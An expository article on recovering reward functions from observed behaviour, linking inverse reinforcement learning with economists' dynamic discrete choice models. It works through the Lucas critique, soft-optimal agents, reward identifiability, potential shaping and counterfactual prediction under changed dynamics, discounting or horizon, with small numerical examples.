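# Recovering reward functions from behaviour for use under changed dynamics or discounting

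## The task and the model of the agent it rests on

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function, the payoffs that its choices aim at, from a record of those choices. Economists have a counterpart, dynamic discrete choice, which they apply to workers, firms and consumers; computer scientists more often study drivers, pilots and robots. The two fields developed separately, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both and shows how close their mathematics has become. As early as 1964, Kalman asked whether someone who sees only an optimal control rule can work out the quadratic cost it minimises. In 1987 Rust extended the economists' model of one-off choices to choices with consequences over time, and in 1998 Russell observed that the machine-learning version of the problem is ill-posed,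 because behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

Some users want the reward so that they can give good advice. Engineers working on Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, which Rawat and Rust say improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Others want to know what the agent would do, or how well it would fare, in unobserved settings where its actions have different consequences or it gives the future a different weight.

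### A firm watched under one tax regime

Suppose an analyst has watched firms buy equipment under a permanent investment tax credit, which cuts a firm's taxes when it buys new equipment, and wants to predict the effect of a temporary one. Lucas (1976) analyses this case in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. In his model, the credit switches on and off from year to year with fixed probabilities, and a firm weighs the price of a machine today against next year's sales plus the worn machine's value at that point. A permanent credit lowers machine prices both this year and next, so the firm saves only on the cost of holding the machine for a year. A credit that will be gone next year lowers only today's price. This gives the firm a strong reason to buy now, because it pays the reduced price and next year owns a machine whose value the credit no longer lowers.

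Write p for the probability that a credit in force lasts another year, q for the probability that an absent one appears next year, ρ for the cost of capital and δ for the rate of depreciation. When the credit comes on, the stock of capital that firms want rises in proportion to

1 + ρ + (q − p)(1 − δ).

With Lucas's figures, ρ = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, this comes to 0.29 for a credit that rarely arrives but then stays (q near 0, p near 1). It comes to 1.99, about seven times as much, for a credit that arrives often and never lasts (q near 1, p near 0). A less extreme pattern, in which the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, gives a ratio of 4.5. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and expected a more realistic lag to reduce this ratio somewhat.

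In a year with a given credit, price and stock of capital, the firm earns the same under all these regimes. The regimes differ only in how the credit comes and goes, and the firm's investment rule already reflects that pattern. An analyst who copied the firm's rule under a permanent credit and used it to predict investment under temporary ones would be wrong by a factor of several.

According to the Lucas critique in economics, decision rules are solutions to a problem, so they change when the problem does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) applies this argument to machine learning. Any reward that reproduces the observed behaviour is enough to imitate the agent in its current environment, but predicting its behaviour in a changed environment may require the specific reward it faces.

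There is some empirical evidence for the effect. In *Investment, Taxation, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Dufour fitted a version of the standard investment equation to American data for 1956–1972 and looked for where it stopped holding. He found a break around the first imposition of the tax credit, in 1964–1966, after which the equation predicted too little investment. The timing and direction fit Lucas's account, though a single break in one country's data could have other causes.

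Rawat and Rust grant that a model that only summarises behaviour can predict the effect of a tax change if the tax has varied enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars had long been among the world's highest and had varied little, so Gillingham and colleagues inferred what car owners wanted and then solved for their behaviour under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel left most Danes better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), a paper on macroeconomic models as training grounds for machine learning, includes a proposition that a learner that only summarises behaviour cannot use data from a single regime to recover behaviour under another, however much data it has. This is consistent with Rawat and Rust's point, which applies only when the tax has varied.

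### States, actions and values

Both literatures describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. For the firm, the state is its capital, the price of its product and whether the credit is in force. The agent receives an immediate payoff, the reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities, called the transition dynamics, depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff one step later relative to the same payoff now. Lucas's cost of capital of 14 per cent corresponds to a γ of 1/1.14, or about 0.88 a year.

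A policy π(a|s) gives the probability with which the agent takes action a in state s. (Economists use "policy" for what governments do; here a tax credit belongs to the environment, and only the firm has a policy.) The value of a policy from state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect by following it:

V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

A value difference is the value of one policy minus that of another from the same start. The observed environment is the P and γ under which the analyst watched the agent. The target environment, P∗ and γ∗, is the one the analyst wants an answer for. In Lucas's case, the tax credit's switching probabilities are part of P, so a new tax rule changes P to P∗ and leaves the reward unchanged. The same kind of change occurs in Rawat and Rust's example, where a self-driving car that has learned from city traffic must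 cope with rural traffic.

### The soft-optimal agent

The textbook agent picks the policy with the highest value, so it typically takes the same action every time it is in a given state. This makes it a poor model of data. Real firms in what looks like the same state do different things, and a single observation of a choice that the model gives probability zero refutes the model. Cao and colleagues add that the textbook agent's choice does not vary smoothly with the reward, the discount factor or the dynamics.

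The usual repair is a bonus for randomness. A soft-optimal agent maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities in a state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ sets how much the bonus counts.

The solution takes a few lines. Let v(s), the soft value function, be the discounted reward plus entropy bonus that the agent expects from state s, and let

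Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')

be what it expects if it takes action a now and behaves optimally afterwards; the sum runs over next states s'. In state s the agent must choose probabilities that maximise the average of Q(s,a) plus λ times their entropy. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). That is the softmax rule:

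π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summing over all actions b.

Putting these probabilities back into the maximum gives the soft Bellman equation,

v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summing over actions a,

and the softmax rule then shortens to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73 per cent of the time at λ = 1, 98 per cent at λ = 0.25 and 55 per cent at λ = 5. The soft value at λ = 1 is 2.31, slightly above the better action's Q-value, because it includes the entropy bonus. As λ goes to zero, the agent's behaviour approaches that of the textbook agent, which always takes the better action.

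The soft Bellman equation has v on both sides, because Q depends on v. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the standard proof that it still has exactly one bounded solution. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for v multiplies the distance between them by at most γ, so repeated application converges to a single solution. A reward, together with P, γ and λ, therefore determines exactly one policy. The difficulty in this subject comes from inferring the reward from the policy.

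### The economists' route to the same rule

Economists explain random-looking choices without assuming that the agent prefers randomness. In their model, the firm sees something that the observer does not, such as a broken machine or a manager's hunch, and this adds a private shock ε(a) to the payoff of each action. The firm takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). It always chooses optimally, and the observer needs probabilities to describe its choices only because the shocks are hidden.

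The result depends on the distribution of the shocks. The convenient choice is the Gumbel distribution, under which a shock falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − m)/λ)) for a location m and a scale λ. Suppose the shocks are independent across actions and periods. The largest of the sums Q(s,a) + ε(a) falls below x only if all of them do, so its distribution is the product of their individual probabilities. The exponents add, which gives another Gumbel distribution with its location raised by λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). If the shocks average zero, the mean of the maximum is exactly the soft value v(s). The probability that action a has the largest sum is exactly the softmax.

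In the economist's model, the entropy bonus is the average of the private payoff shocks that the observer does not see. The firm is more likely to take an action when that action's shock is favourable, so the shocks it collects do not average zero. Given that it chose a, the expected shock is −λ log π(a|s), and averaging this over actions gives the entropy bonus, λH.

Kang states the equivalence as a theorem for λ = 1 and shocks with mean zero. (A nonzero mean adds a constant to all values and does not change behaviour.) In both models, the same reward and discount factor give the same Q, policy and distribution over everything an observer records, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) had already written the economists' model as a Markov decision process with shocks to the actions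 and related it to inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. When γ = 0, future rewards have no effect and the model reduces to the multinomial logit, the static choice model from which Rust started.

The two accounts still differ as descriptions of psychology. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of a policy, and they call the Gumbel and independence assumptions restrictive and motivated by computation. The difference also matters for welfare, because anyone who believes the shocks are real has reason to count them as payoffs. The equivalence does not establish whether real agents are soft-optimal. Below, value means discounted reward without the bonus unless specified as soft value.

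### What the analyst knows and what the data could settle

In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) counts the analysis of what is needed to recover causal quantities from data among the major contributions of twentieth-century econometrics. Economists call this the identification problem. It concerns what could be learned from unlimited data, and they treat it separately from estimation, where only the sample at hand is available.

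The policy can be identified by counting, as Cao and colleagues do. The share of visits to state s on which the agent took action a converges to π(a|s), and a similar count gives P(s'|s,a). A soft-optimal agent eventually tries every action, so the counts cover every action in every state provided that the agent can get from any state to any other. If a firm invests on 300 of 400 visits to a state, the estimate is 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.02, and a hundred times as much data cuts the error to about 0.002. But if two rewards both produce 0.75 in that state and agree with the observed choices in all the others, no amount of further data on the same firm in the same environment will distinguish them.

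For this reason, most theoretical work takes the policy and P as known instead of estimating them from counts. Taking P as known also implicitly assumes that the agent believes in the same probabilities the analyst has counted, which economists call rational expectations. The discount factor γ is usually taken as known too, because learning it from choices requires further assumptions or other sources of information, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The temperature λ is set by convention. Doubling λ and every reward does not change any choice probabilities, so van der Laan and colleagues set λ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. Converting those units to money requires a payoff whose monetary value the analyst already knows.

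### Four quantities an analyst may want

Most people want the reward table to compute a counterfactual, which is some quantity for a target environment. How much of the reward they need depends on which quantity they want.

One such quantity is the difference in value between two given policies, such as how much more a firm would earn, in expected discounted terms, by replacing its machines every five years instead of every eight. Someone choosing between the two needs only a ranking, which is the sign of that difference. A finance ministry planning a temporary credit wants the agent's new behaviour, which is the policy that a soft-optimal firm with the same reward would adopt under P∗ and γ∗. A buyer of the firm wants a level of value, which is how much the firm is worth. Levels are especially hard to recover because adding a constant c to every reward changes no choice and no value difference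 in an infinite-horizon problem, but raises every level by c/(1 − γ), or 10c at γ = 0.9.

Knowing how an agent would behave after a change is not always enough to know how the change would affect its value. *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (2026) studies a subsidy to one of a firm's actions, in cases where the data determine exactly how often the firm would take each action under the subsidy. The resulting change in the firm's long-run average value can still differ among the rewards that fit the data. Two linear programs give lower and upper bounds on this change. If the lower bound is above zero, the subsidy raises value under all of those rewards, so an analyst can learn the sign of the change without identifying the true reward.

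So the analyst should first decide which of these quantities to determine, and for which P∗ and γ∗. The next step is to describe all the compatible rewards, those that would produce the observed policy in the observed environment. If they all give the same answer, the data suffice. Otherwise, the analyst needs more data, perhaps from a second environment, or an assumption about the reward.

Making the assumption first yields a single reward and a single answer, but that answer can be biased. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes an example from Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, who studied firms entering and leaving a market. The data cannot separate an incumbent's fixed cost, a newcomer's entry cost and the scrap value of a firm that exits. A conventional restriction on these components makes the estimate unique, but it introduces important biases when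 the analyst changes the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

After these steps, the analyst estimates the reward and then checks it. Every compatible reward reproduces the observed choices equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that the analyst has picked the right one. The check has to use other evidence, such as the agent's behaviour after a real change of regime.

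## What one observed policy reveals about the reward

The choice probabilities of a soft-optimal agent show how much better one action is than another in the same state, counting both the immediate reward and the value of what follows. They don't show how much of the difference comes from each. Someone who stays in a dull job may enjoy it more than an observer would guess, or may expect a promotion. Cao and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning to this ambiguity. Their first theorem describes all the reward functions consistent with a perfectly known policy.

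### One reward for every value function

The derivation starts from the softmax rule in its short form, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Writing out Q(s,a) as r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

Any reward that produces the observed policy must therefore have this form, with v as its soft value function. The analyst knows π, P, γ and λ, so only v is unknown.

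Unfortunately, every v works. Pick any numbers at all for v, one per state, and define r by the formula. Then r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and putting this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation gives

λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

where the sums run over actions and the last step holds because probabilities add up to one. So the invented v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. That equation has only one bounded solution, which means that v really is the reward's soft value function, and the softmax rule then gives back the observed π.

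This is Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues: for a policy that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that yields that policy with v as its soft value function. (They prove the uniqueness step from scratch, with Jensen's inequality.)

### Two rewards behind the same coin flips

A small example shows how different two compatible rewards can be. There are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "go to 1" and "go to 2", which always succeed. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states.

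The obvious reading is that the agent does not care where it is. Reward A comes from setting v = 0 in both states to match this reading, and the formula then gives a reward of log 0.5 = −0.693 for everything. Reward B comes from setting v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 10.

| State | Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 1 | go to 2 | −0.693 | −9.693 |
| 2 | go to 1 | −0.693 | 9.307 |
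| 2 | go to 2 | −0.693 | 0.307 |

Reward B gives 10 more than reward A for every step that begins in state 2, and 9 less for every choice of "go to 2". The extra 10 arrives one step after that choice, so at γ = 0.9 it is worth 9 when the agent chooses. The two differences cancel, and the agent chooses either action with probability 1/2.

The Q-values confirm this. In state 1, "go to 1" has a Q-value of −0.693 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.693, and "go to 2" has −9.693 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.693. In state 2, both actions have a Q-value of 9.307. Equal Q-values mean equal probabilities, and the soft value in each state is the common Q-value plus log 2. This gives 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, which match the values used to compute the Q-values.

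### How much remains open

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, the reward table has nk entries. The policy gives k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, because the probabilities must sum to one. That makes n(k − 1) in total, which leaves n free numbers, one per state. The two-state example has four rewards, two observed probabilities and two free numbers.

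The undetermined share of the reward table is 1/k, whatever the number of states. It is half for a firm that only decides whether to invest, and a tenth for a driver choosing among ten routes. One of the n free numbers matters little, because adding the same constant to v in every state only adds a constant to every reward. The other n − 1 numbers measure how much better one state is than another. The example has one such number, v(2) − v(1), which is 0 under reward A and 10 under reward B.

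A deadline does not remove this freedom if the reward can vary over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for an agent that stops after T steps, with a time index on the policy, the reward and the value function, and with the value after the last step set to zero. The policy now differs from step to step, which gives the analyst T times as many facts, but there are also T times as many reward values to recover, and one free number remains for each state at each step.

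Economists had reached the same conclusion almost twenty years before Cao and colleagues. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied a two-period model and showed that an analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks, and the agent's preferences about one reference action in both periods. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data, but if the analyst fixes these quantities differently, another set fits just as well. This is the same freedom as in Theorem 1, because knowing the reward of one action in each state would turn the formula for r into n linear equations for the n unknown values v(s), so one can treat either the reference rewards or the values as the free numbers.

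Magnac and Thesmar also show what the analyst loses by moving from static to dynamic choice. If γ = 0, the formula for r implies

r(s,a) − r(s,b) = λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ),

so the policy fixes the difference in reward between any two actions in the same state. When the future counts, the expected value of the next state enters as well, and it generally differs between the two actions. In state 1 of the example, the actions pay the same under reward A, and under reward B "go to 1" pays 9 more. So even the modest claim that the agent finds two actions equally pleasant goes beyond the evidence.

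### Potential shaping

Subtracting one compatible reward r from another, r', removes the log π term. What remains is

r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) φ(s'),

where φ is the difference between their soft value functions. Adding a term of this kind to a reward is called potential shaping, and φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where they asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. (They wrote the term with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because φ can be any function.) Reward B is reward A shaped with φ(1) = 0 and φ(2) = 10.

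Kang gives a short proof that shaping does not change a soft-optimal agent's policy. Shaping adds φ(s) to Q(s,a) for every action in state s, and the softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state, so the action probabilities stay the same.

The 1999 result and Theorem 1 are easy to confuse because both involve shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell looked for reward changes that are safe for a textbook agent in every environment. They found that shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are safe, and that any other change may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Cao and colleagues consider a soft-optimal agent in one known environment. They point out that in a single environment, many changes besides shaping also leave a textbook agent's best action in place. For the soft-optimal agent, only shaping leaves the policy unchanged.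 Even rescaling alters it, because doubling the rewards at a fixed temperature makes the agent's choices less random.

The set of compatible rewards is even larger if a reward r(s,a,s') may depend on the next state s'. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a second kind of change, S'-redistribution, as any change that preserves the average reward of each action in each state, weighting next states by their observed probabilities. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chances, depending on the next state, both rewards can be replaced by 5. The reward for a transition that never happens can be anything. In the two-state example, "go to 1" never leads to state 2, so a reward of a million for that outcome would not affect the data.

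Cao and colleagues note that letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing of substance in a single fixed environment, because an analyst can replace r(s,a,s') with its average over next states, r(s,a). But that average depends on the observed transition probabilities P, so two rewards with equal averages under P can have unequal averages in an environment with different transition probabilities.

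### Why a strictly optimal agent reveals less

Early work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed an agent that always takes a best action. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the agent takes action a in state s, then Q(s,a) is at least as large as the Q-value of every other action in s. With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) inequalities, which leave a region of possible rewards with the full nk dimensions of the space of reward tables. A soft-optimal agent would instead give n(k − 1) equations, which confine the rewards to an n-dimensional slice of that space.

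Some of the rewards in that region are useless. Cao and colleagues mention a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Another reward gives a positive value to whatever the agent was seen to do and zero to everything else. That value can be any positive number and can differ from state to state.

Ng and Russell narrowed the problem by supposing that the reward depends only on the state. Oh sets out the argument in a set of lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. All actions in a state then pay the same, so the immediate reward drops out of the comparison, and the policy is optimal if and only if

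Σ P(s'|s,a₁) V(s') ≥ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

for every state s and every action a, where a₁ is the action the agent takes and V is the value of its policy.

Suppose an agent in the two-state world always goes to state 1, and let R(1) and R(2) be the rewards of the two states. Staying in state 1 forever is worth 10 R(1), and starting in state 2 and then moving to state 1 is worth R(2) + 9 R(1). The inequality requires the first value to be at least as large as the second, which reduces to R(1) ≥ R(2). R(1) could exceed R(2) by any amount, or the two could be equal and the agent indifferent.

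Now suppose the agent is soft-optimal with λ = 1 and goes to state 1 73 per cent of the time from both states. Both states offer the same two destinations, so v(1) − v(2) equals R(1) − R(2), and the log-odds of choosing "go to 1" are 0.9 times that gap. Odds of 73 to 27 have a logarithm of 1, so the gap must be 1/0.9, or 1.11. The analyst has learned the size of the gap, whereas the strictly optimal agent's behaviour revealed only its sign. Both inferences rely partly on the assumption that reward depends only on the state, but the extra information here comes entirely from the agent's mistakes.

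According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell proposed a maximum-margin rule for choosing among the many reward functions consistent with the observed policy. The rule requires the agent's cumulative reward to exceed that of any alternative policy by a margin. It yields a definite answer and a convenient algorithm, but it only breaks ties and gives no reason to think that the agent's own reward has the largest margin.

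The soft-optimal model provides extra information because it makes the strong assumption that the frequency of an inferior action measures how inferior it is. An analyst with the wrong model of mistakes will misjudge how inferior the actions are. Even with the right model, the information becomes hard to collect as the agent approaches optimal behaviour. When λ = 0.1, for example, an agent choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 takes the worse one about once in 22,000 visits to the state.

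### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

One observed policy seems to reveal very little about the reward, but the analyst may only need to know which of two policies is better. Every reward compatible with the observed policy gives the same difference in value between the two, provided that the environment doesn't change and both policies start from the same state.

The proof is short. Take any policy μ and any compatible reward r, with soft value function v, and follow μ from a starting state s₀. By the formula for r, the value of μ is

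V_μ(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] + E[ Σ ( γᵗ v(sₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹ v(sₜ₊₁) ) ],

where the expectations are over the states and actions that μ produces. In the second sum, each step subtracts what the next step adds back. Everything cancels except the first term, v(s₀), because γᵗ v(sₜ) shrinks to zero as t grows. Therefore

V_μ(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] + v(s₀).

The unknown v now appears only through the starting state, which does not depend on μ. Switching from one compatible reward to another therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the differences between policies' values stay the same.

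van der Laan and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that log π can stand in for the reward (they set λ = 1). It is the compatible reward with v = 0, and the analyst can compute it from observed choices alone. The first term in the last equation has a simple meaning: it is the discounted log-probability, according to the observed agent's habits, of the actions that μ takes. A policy scores badly if it keeps doing things that the agent rarely does.

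In the two-state example, "always go to 1" from state 1 yields −0.693 at every step under both rewards, so its value is −0.693/(1 − 0.9) = −6.93. "Always go to 2" also has value −6.93 under reward A. Under reward B, it yields −9.693 once and 0.307 at every later step, so its value is −9.693 + 0.9 × 0.307/0.1 = −6.93. The two policies therefore have equal value under both rewards, even though the rewards differ on nearly every transition.

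For the agent that goes to state 1 with probability 0.73, the logarithms of the two action probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313, so "always go to 1" scores −3.13 and "always go to 2" scores −13.13. The first policy is better by 10, in units where λ = 1. Every reward compatible with this agent's behaviour gives the same difference. Under the state-only reward found above, for example, the first policy starting from state 1 earns 1.11 more at every step but the initial one, and 9 × 1.11 = 10.

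With log π as the stand-in reward, a state in which the agent has only one option gets a reward of zero, the highest possible, even if the agent hates being there. The dislike still shows up in log π because an agent that hates a state rarely takes the actions that lead to it. Those actions have very negative log-probabilities, so any policy that goes there is penalised on the way in.

An agent that starts in the hated state incurs no such penalty, so the result requires a common starting state. An agent following "always go to 1" does equally well from either state under reward A, but under reward B it does better by 10 if it starts in state 2. The analyst therefore cannot infer from one observed policy where the agent would prefer to start, even in the observed environment.

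If a process ends in state s_T after T steps, the cancellation leaves v(s₀) − γᵀ v(s_T). The second term may depend on the policy, because different policies can end the process in different states or at different times. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in terminal states, whose reward they also fix at zero.

Magnac and Thesmar had already found that, given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the analyst can recover the difference in value between two plans from the data without knowing the reference action's payoffs. One plan takes some action now and the reference action next period, and the other takes the reference action in both periods. Both plans follow the optimal policy after that. In the example, suppose the reference action is "go to 1" and both plans start in state 1. Under reward B, going to state 2 and back gives a discounted reward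 of −9.693 + 0.9 × 9.307 = −1.317, and staying in state 1 for two steps gives −0.693 × 1.9 = −1.317. Both plans end in state 1, so their later values are also equal. Under reward A, the plans tie trivially.

An analyst who only wants to compare policies in the observed environment has a much easier task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves the same invariance and concludes that behaviour cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, is enough. The analyst then evaluates each policy using the logarithm of the predicted probabilities as the reward. The paper relates this to an older result by the economists Hotz and Miller, who showed that when the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, the log-odds of observed choices reveal differences in value.

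Van der Laan and colleagues extend the idea to an agent that adapts after losing some of its actions, as when a platform withdraws an option. If the discount factor and the transition probabilities of the remaining actions stay the same, shaping still shifts the Q-values of all the remaining actions in a state by the same amount, so every compatible reward predicts the same new behaviour. The analyst can compute this behaviour from log π, and can also compute the agent's gain or loss in discounted reward relative to its old policy.

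Even so, log π is not a plausible account of what the agent wants. Its soft value is zero in every state, so an agent with this reward would have no reason to prefer one future to another and would behave the same way if it ignored the future. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum entropy methods tacitly assume such a reward when they treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. The assumption is harmless for comparing policies in the observed environment, because there the analyst can choose v freely. But the terms in the proof cancel only if the new trajectories are generated with the same P and γ that appear in the formula for r. Otherwise, the leftover terms generally depend on the policy, and rewards A and B can rank policies differently.

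## Which questions survive a change of dynamics, discount factor or horizon

Two compatible rewards differ by shaping terms that cancel out of every policy comparison in the observed environment. In a target environment, these terms no longer cancel exactly because they contain the old dynamics and discount factor. The remainder is the error from picking the wrong compatible reward.

### The part that does not cancel

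Let r be the analyst's reward and r' the agent's own. Both fit the observed behaviour, so they differ by shaping:

r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = φ(s) − γ Pφ(s,a)

for some function φ. Here Pφ(s,a) is short for Σ P(s'|s,a) φ(s'), the average of φ over the next state.

Now let an agent follow a policy μ in the target environment. The value of μ under r' minus its value under r is

E∗[ Σ γ∗ᵗ ( φ(Sₜ) − γ Pφ(Sₜ,Aₜ) ) ],

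where E∗ averages over the states and actions that μ produces under P∗. The sum would collapse to its first term if each step subtracted γ∗P∗φ, because that is what the next step adds back on average. Each step subtracts γPφ instead. Adding and subtracting γ∗P∗φ gives

E[φ(S₀)] + E∗[ Σ γ∗ᵗ ( γ∗P∗φ − γPφ )(Sₜ,Aₜ) ].

The term E[φ(S₀)] depends only on the starting state, so it cancels when comparing two policies that start from the same place. The remaining sum depends on the actions the policy takes, so it generally differs between policies. It is zero for every policy if P∗ = P and γ∗ = γ, the case covered in the previous section.

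The error is proportional to φ, and φ can be any function. If some φ shifts a comparison between two policies by 1, then 1,000φ shifts it by 1,000 and −1,000φ by −1,000. So when the error does not cancel, the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour give every possible value for the comparison, and we cannot tell even which policy is better. Bounding the comparison requires limits on the reward, which a later section discusses.

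Without estimating a reward, an analyst can check whether two policies differ in value by the same amount under every compatible reward. For each policy, the analyst computes the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state of the target environment, and multiplies these numbers by the table γ∗P∗ − γP. If the results match, the difference in value is the same under every compatible reward. When the discount factor stays the same, the results always match if neither policy takes an action whose consequences have changed.

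### The coin-flipping agent in new surroundings

The two-state agent from the previous section chooses "go to 1" and "go to 2" with equal probability when γ = 0.9. Under reward A, every choice gives a reward of −0.693. Reward B adds 10 to reward A for each step that begins in state 2 and subtracts 9 for each choice of "go to 2".

Suppose the agent becomes less patient, so that γ∗ = 0.5. Under reward A, it still has no preference between the states and goes to state 1 half the time. Under reward B, being in state 2 is still worth 10 more than being in state 1, but discounting by one step reduces that difference to 5. The charge is still 9, so "go to 1" has the higher Q-value by 4, and the agent chooses it 98.2 per cent of the time.

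The policy comparison changes too. Starting from state 1 under reward B, "always go to 1" is worth −0.693/0.5 = −1.386, and "always go to 2" is worth −9.693 + 0.5 × 0.307/0.5 = −9.386. "Always go to 2" is therefore worse by 8, whereas the two policies are equal under reward A. The error formula gives the same difference: each choice of "go to 2" contributes (0.5 − 0.9) × 10 = −4, and −4 at every step has a discounted sum of −4/0.5 = −8. A third compatible reward, with φ(2) = −10, makes "always go to 2" better by 8, and the agent then goes to state 1 only 1.8 per cent of the time.

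For a change in dynamics, γ returns to 0.9 and "go to 2" now lands in state 1 half the time. Under reward B, the agent loses 9 by choosing "go to 2" and gains a half chance of reaching state 2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. It therefore chooses "go to 2" only 1.1 per cent of the time. "Always go to 2" is worse than "always go to 1" by 4.5 at every step, or 45 in total. Under reward A, the agent still chooses each action half the time and the two policies still tie.

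A deadline has a milder effect. If P and γ stay the same but the process stops after T steps, the policy-dependent part of the error is

−γᵀ E[φ(S_T)].

Under reward B, "always go to 2" is now worse than "always go to 1" by 9 if T = 1, by 3.49 if T = 10 and by 0.05 if T = 50. The compatible rewards differ only in the value they assign to the state where the agent finishes, and discounting shrinks that difference as T grows. If all the policies being compared finish in the same state, the difference does not affect the comparison.

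The disagreement appears in the agent's predicted behaviour at the last step. Under reward B, an agent with a deadline chooses between the two states with equal probability at every earlier step. At the last step, moving to the other state would incur a penalty of 9 with no time left to benefit from being there, so the agent goes to state 1 with probability 0.9999. In larger problems, the deadline can affect earlier steps too.

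Reward A makes the same prediction in all these environments because it is log π, whose soft value is zero in every state under any P∗ and γ∗. At an unchanged temperature, an agent with this reward keeps the same policy however the dynamics or discounting change. An analyst who uses log π as the reward in a new environment is therefore predicting that the agent will keep its old policy, which is the mistake Lucas described. Van der Laan and colleagues include the value of an agent that maximises log π under new, known dynamics among the quantities their method can estimate. The data determine this value, but it describes the real agent only if that agent's reward is log π or differs from it in ways that don't matter in the new environment.

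### Paying for the attempt or for the arrival

Reward B subtracts 9 when the agent chooses "go to 2". That choice always succeeds in the observed environment, so subtracting 9 when the agent arrives in state 2 would fit the data equally well. The two descriptions give different rewards only when the action can fail.

Suppose again that "go to 2" lands in state 1 half the time, and subtract the 9 only when the agent arrives in state 2. From state 1, the average immediate reward for "go to 2" is now −0.693 − 4.5 = −5.193. The half chance of reaching state 2 adds 4.5 in discounted future value, so the action's Q-value is −0.693, the same as for "go to 1", and the agent still chooses each action with equal probability. The same cancellation occurs in state 2.

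If two rewards differ by φ(s) − γφ(s') on each transition from s to s', they have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, because the intermediate terms cancel along every path. The terms no longer cancel if γ changes. Ng, Harada and Russell wrote shaping in this form, which is why they could call it safe in every environment. Cao and colleagues instead write the reward as r(s,a), so the difference contains an average of φ over next states, weighted by the observed transition probabilities. That average stays fixed when the probabilities change, so the terms may no longer cancel.

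Writing every reward as a reward for arrival isn't enough to avoid the problem. When a reward may depend on the next state, it can be changed by S'-redistribution, which alters the rewards for particular next states but preserves the average reward of each action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed that such changes don't affect the observed behaviour. The attempt and arrival versions of reward B differ in exactly this way. They assign different rewards to choosing "go to 2" and landing in state 1, a transition that never happened while the analyst was watching.

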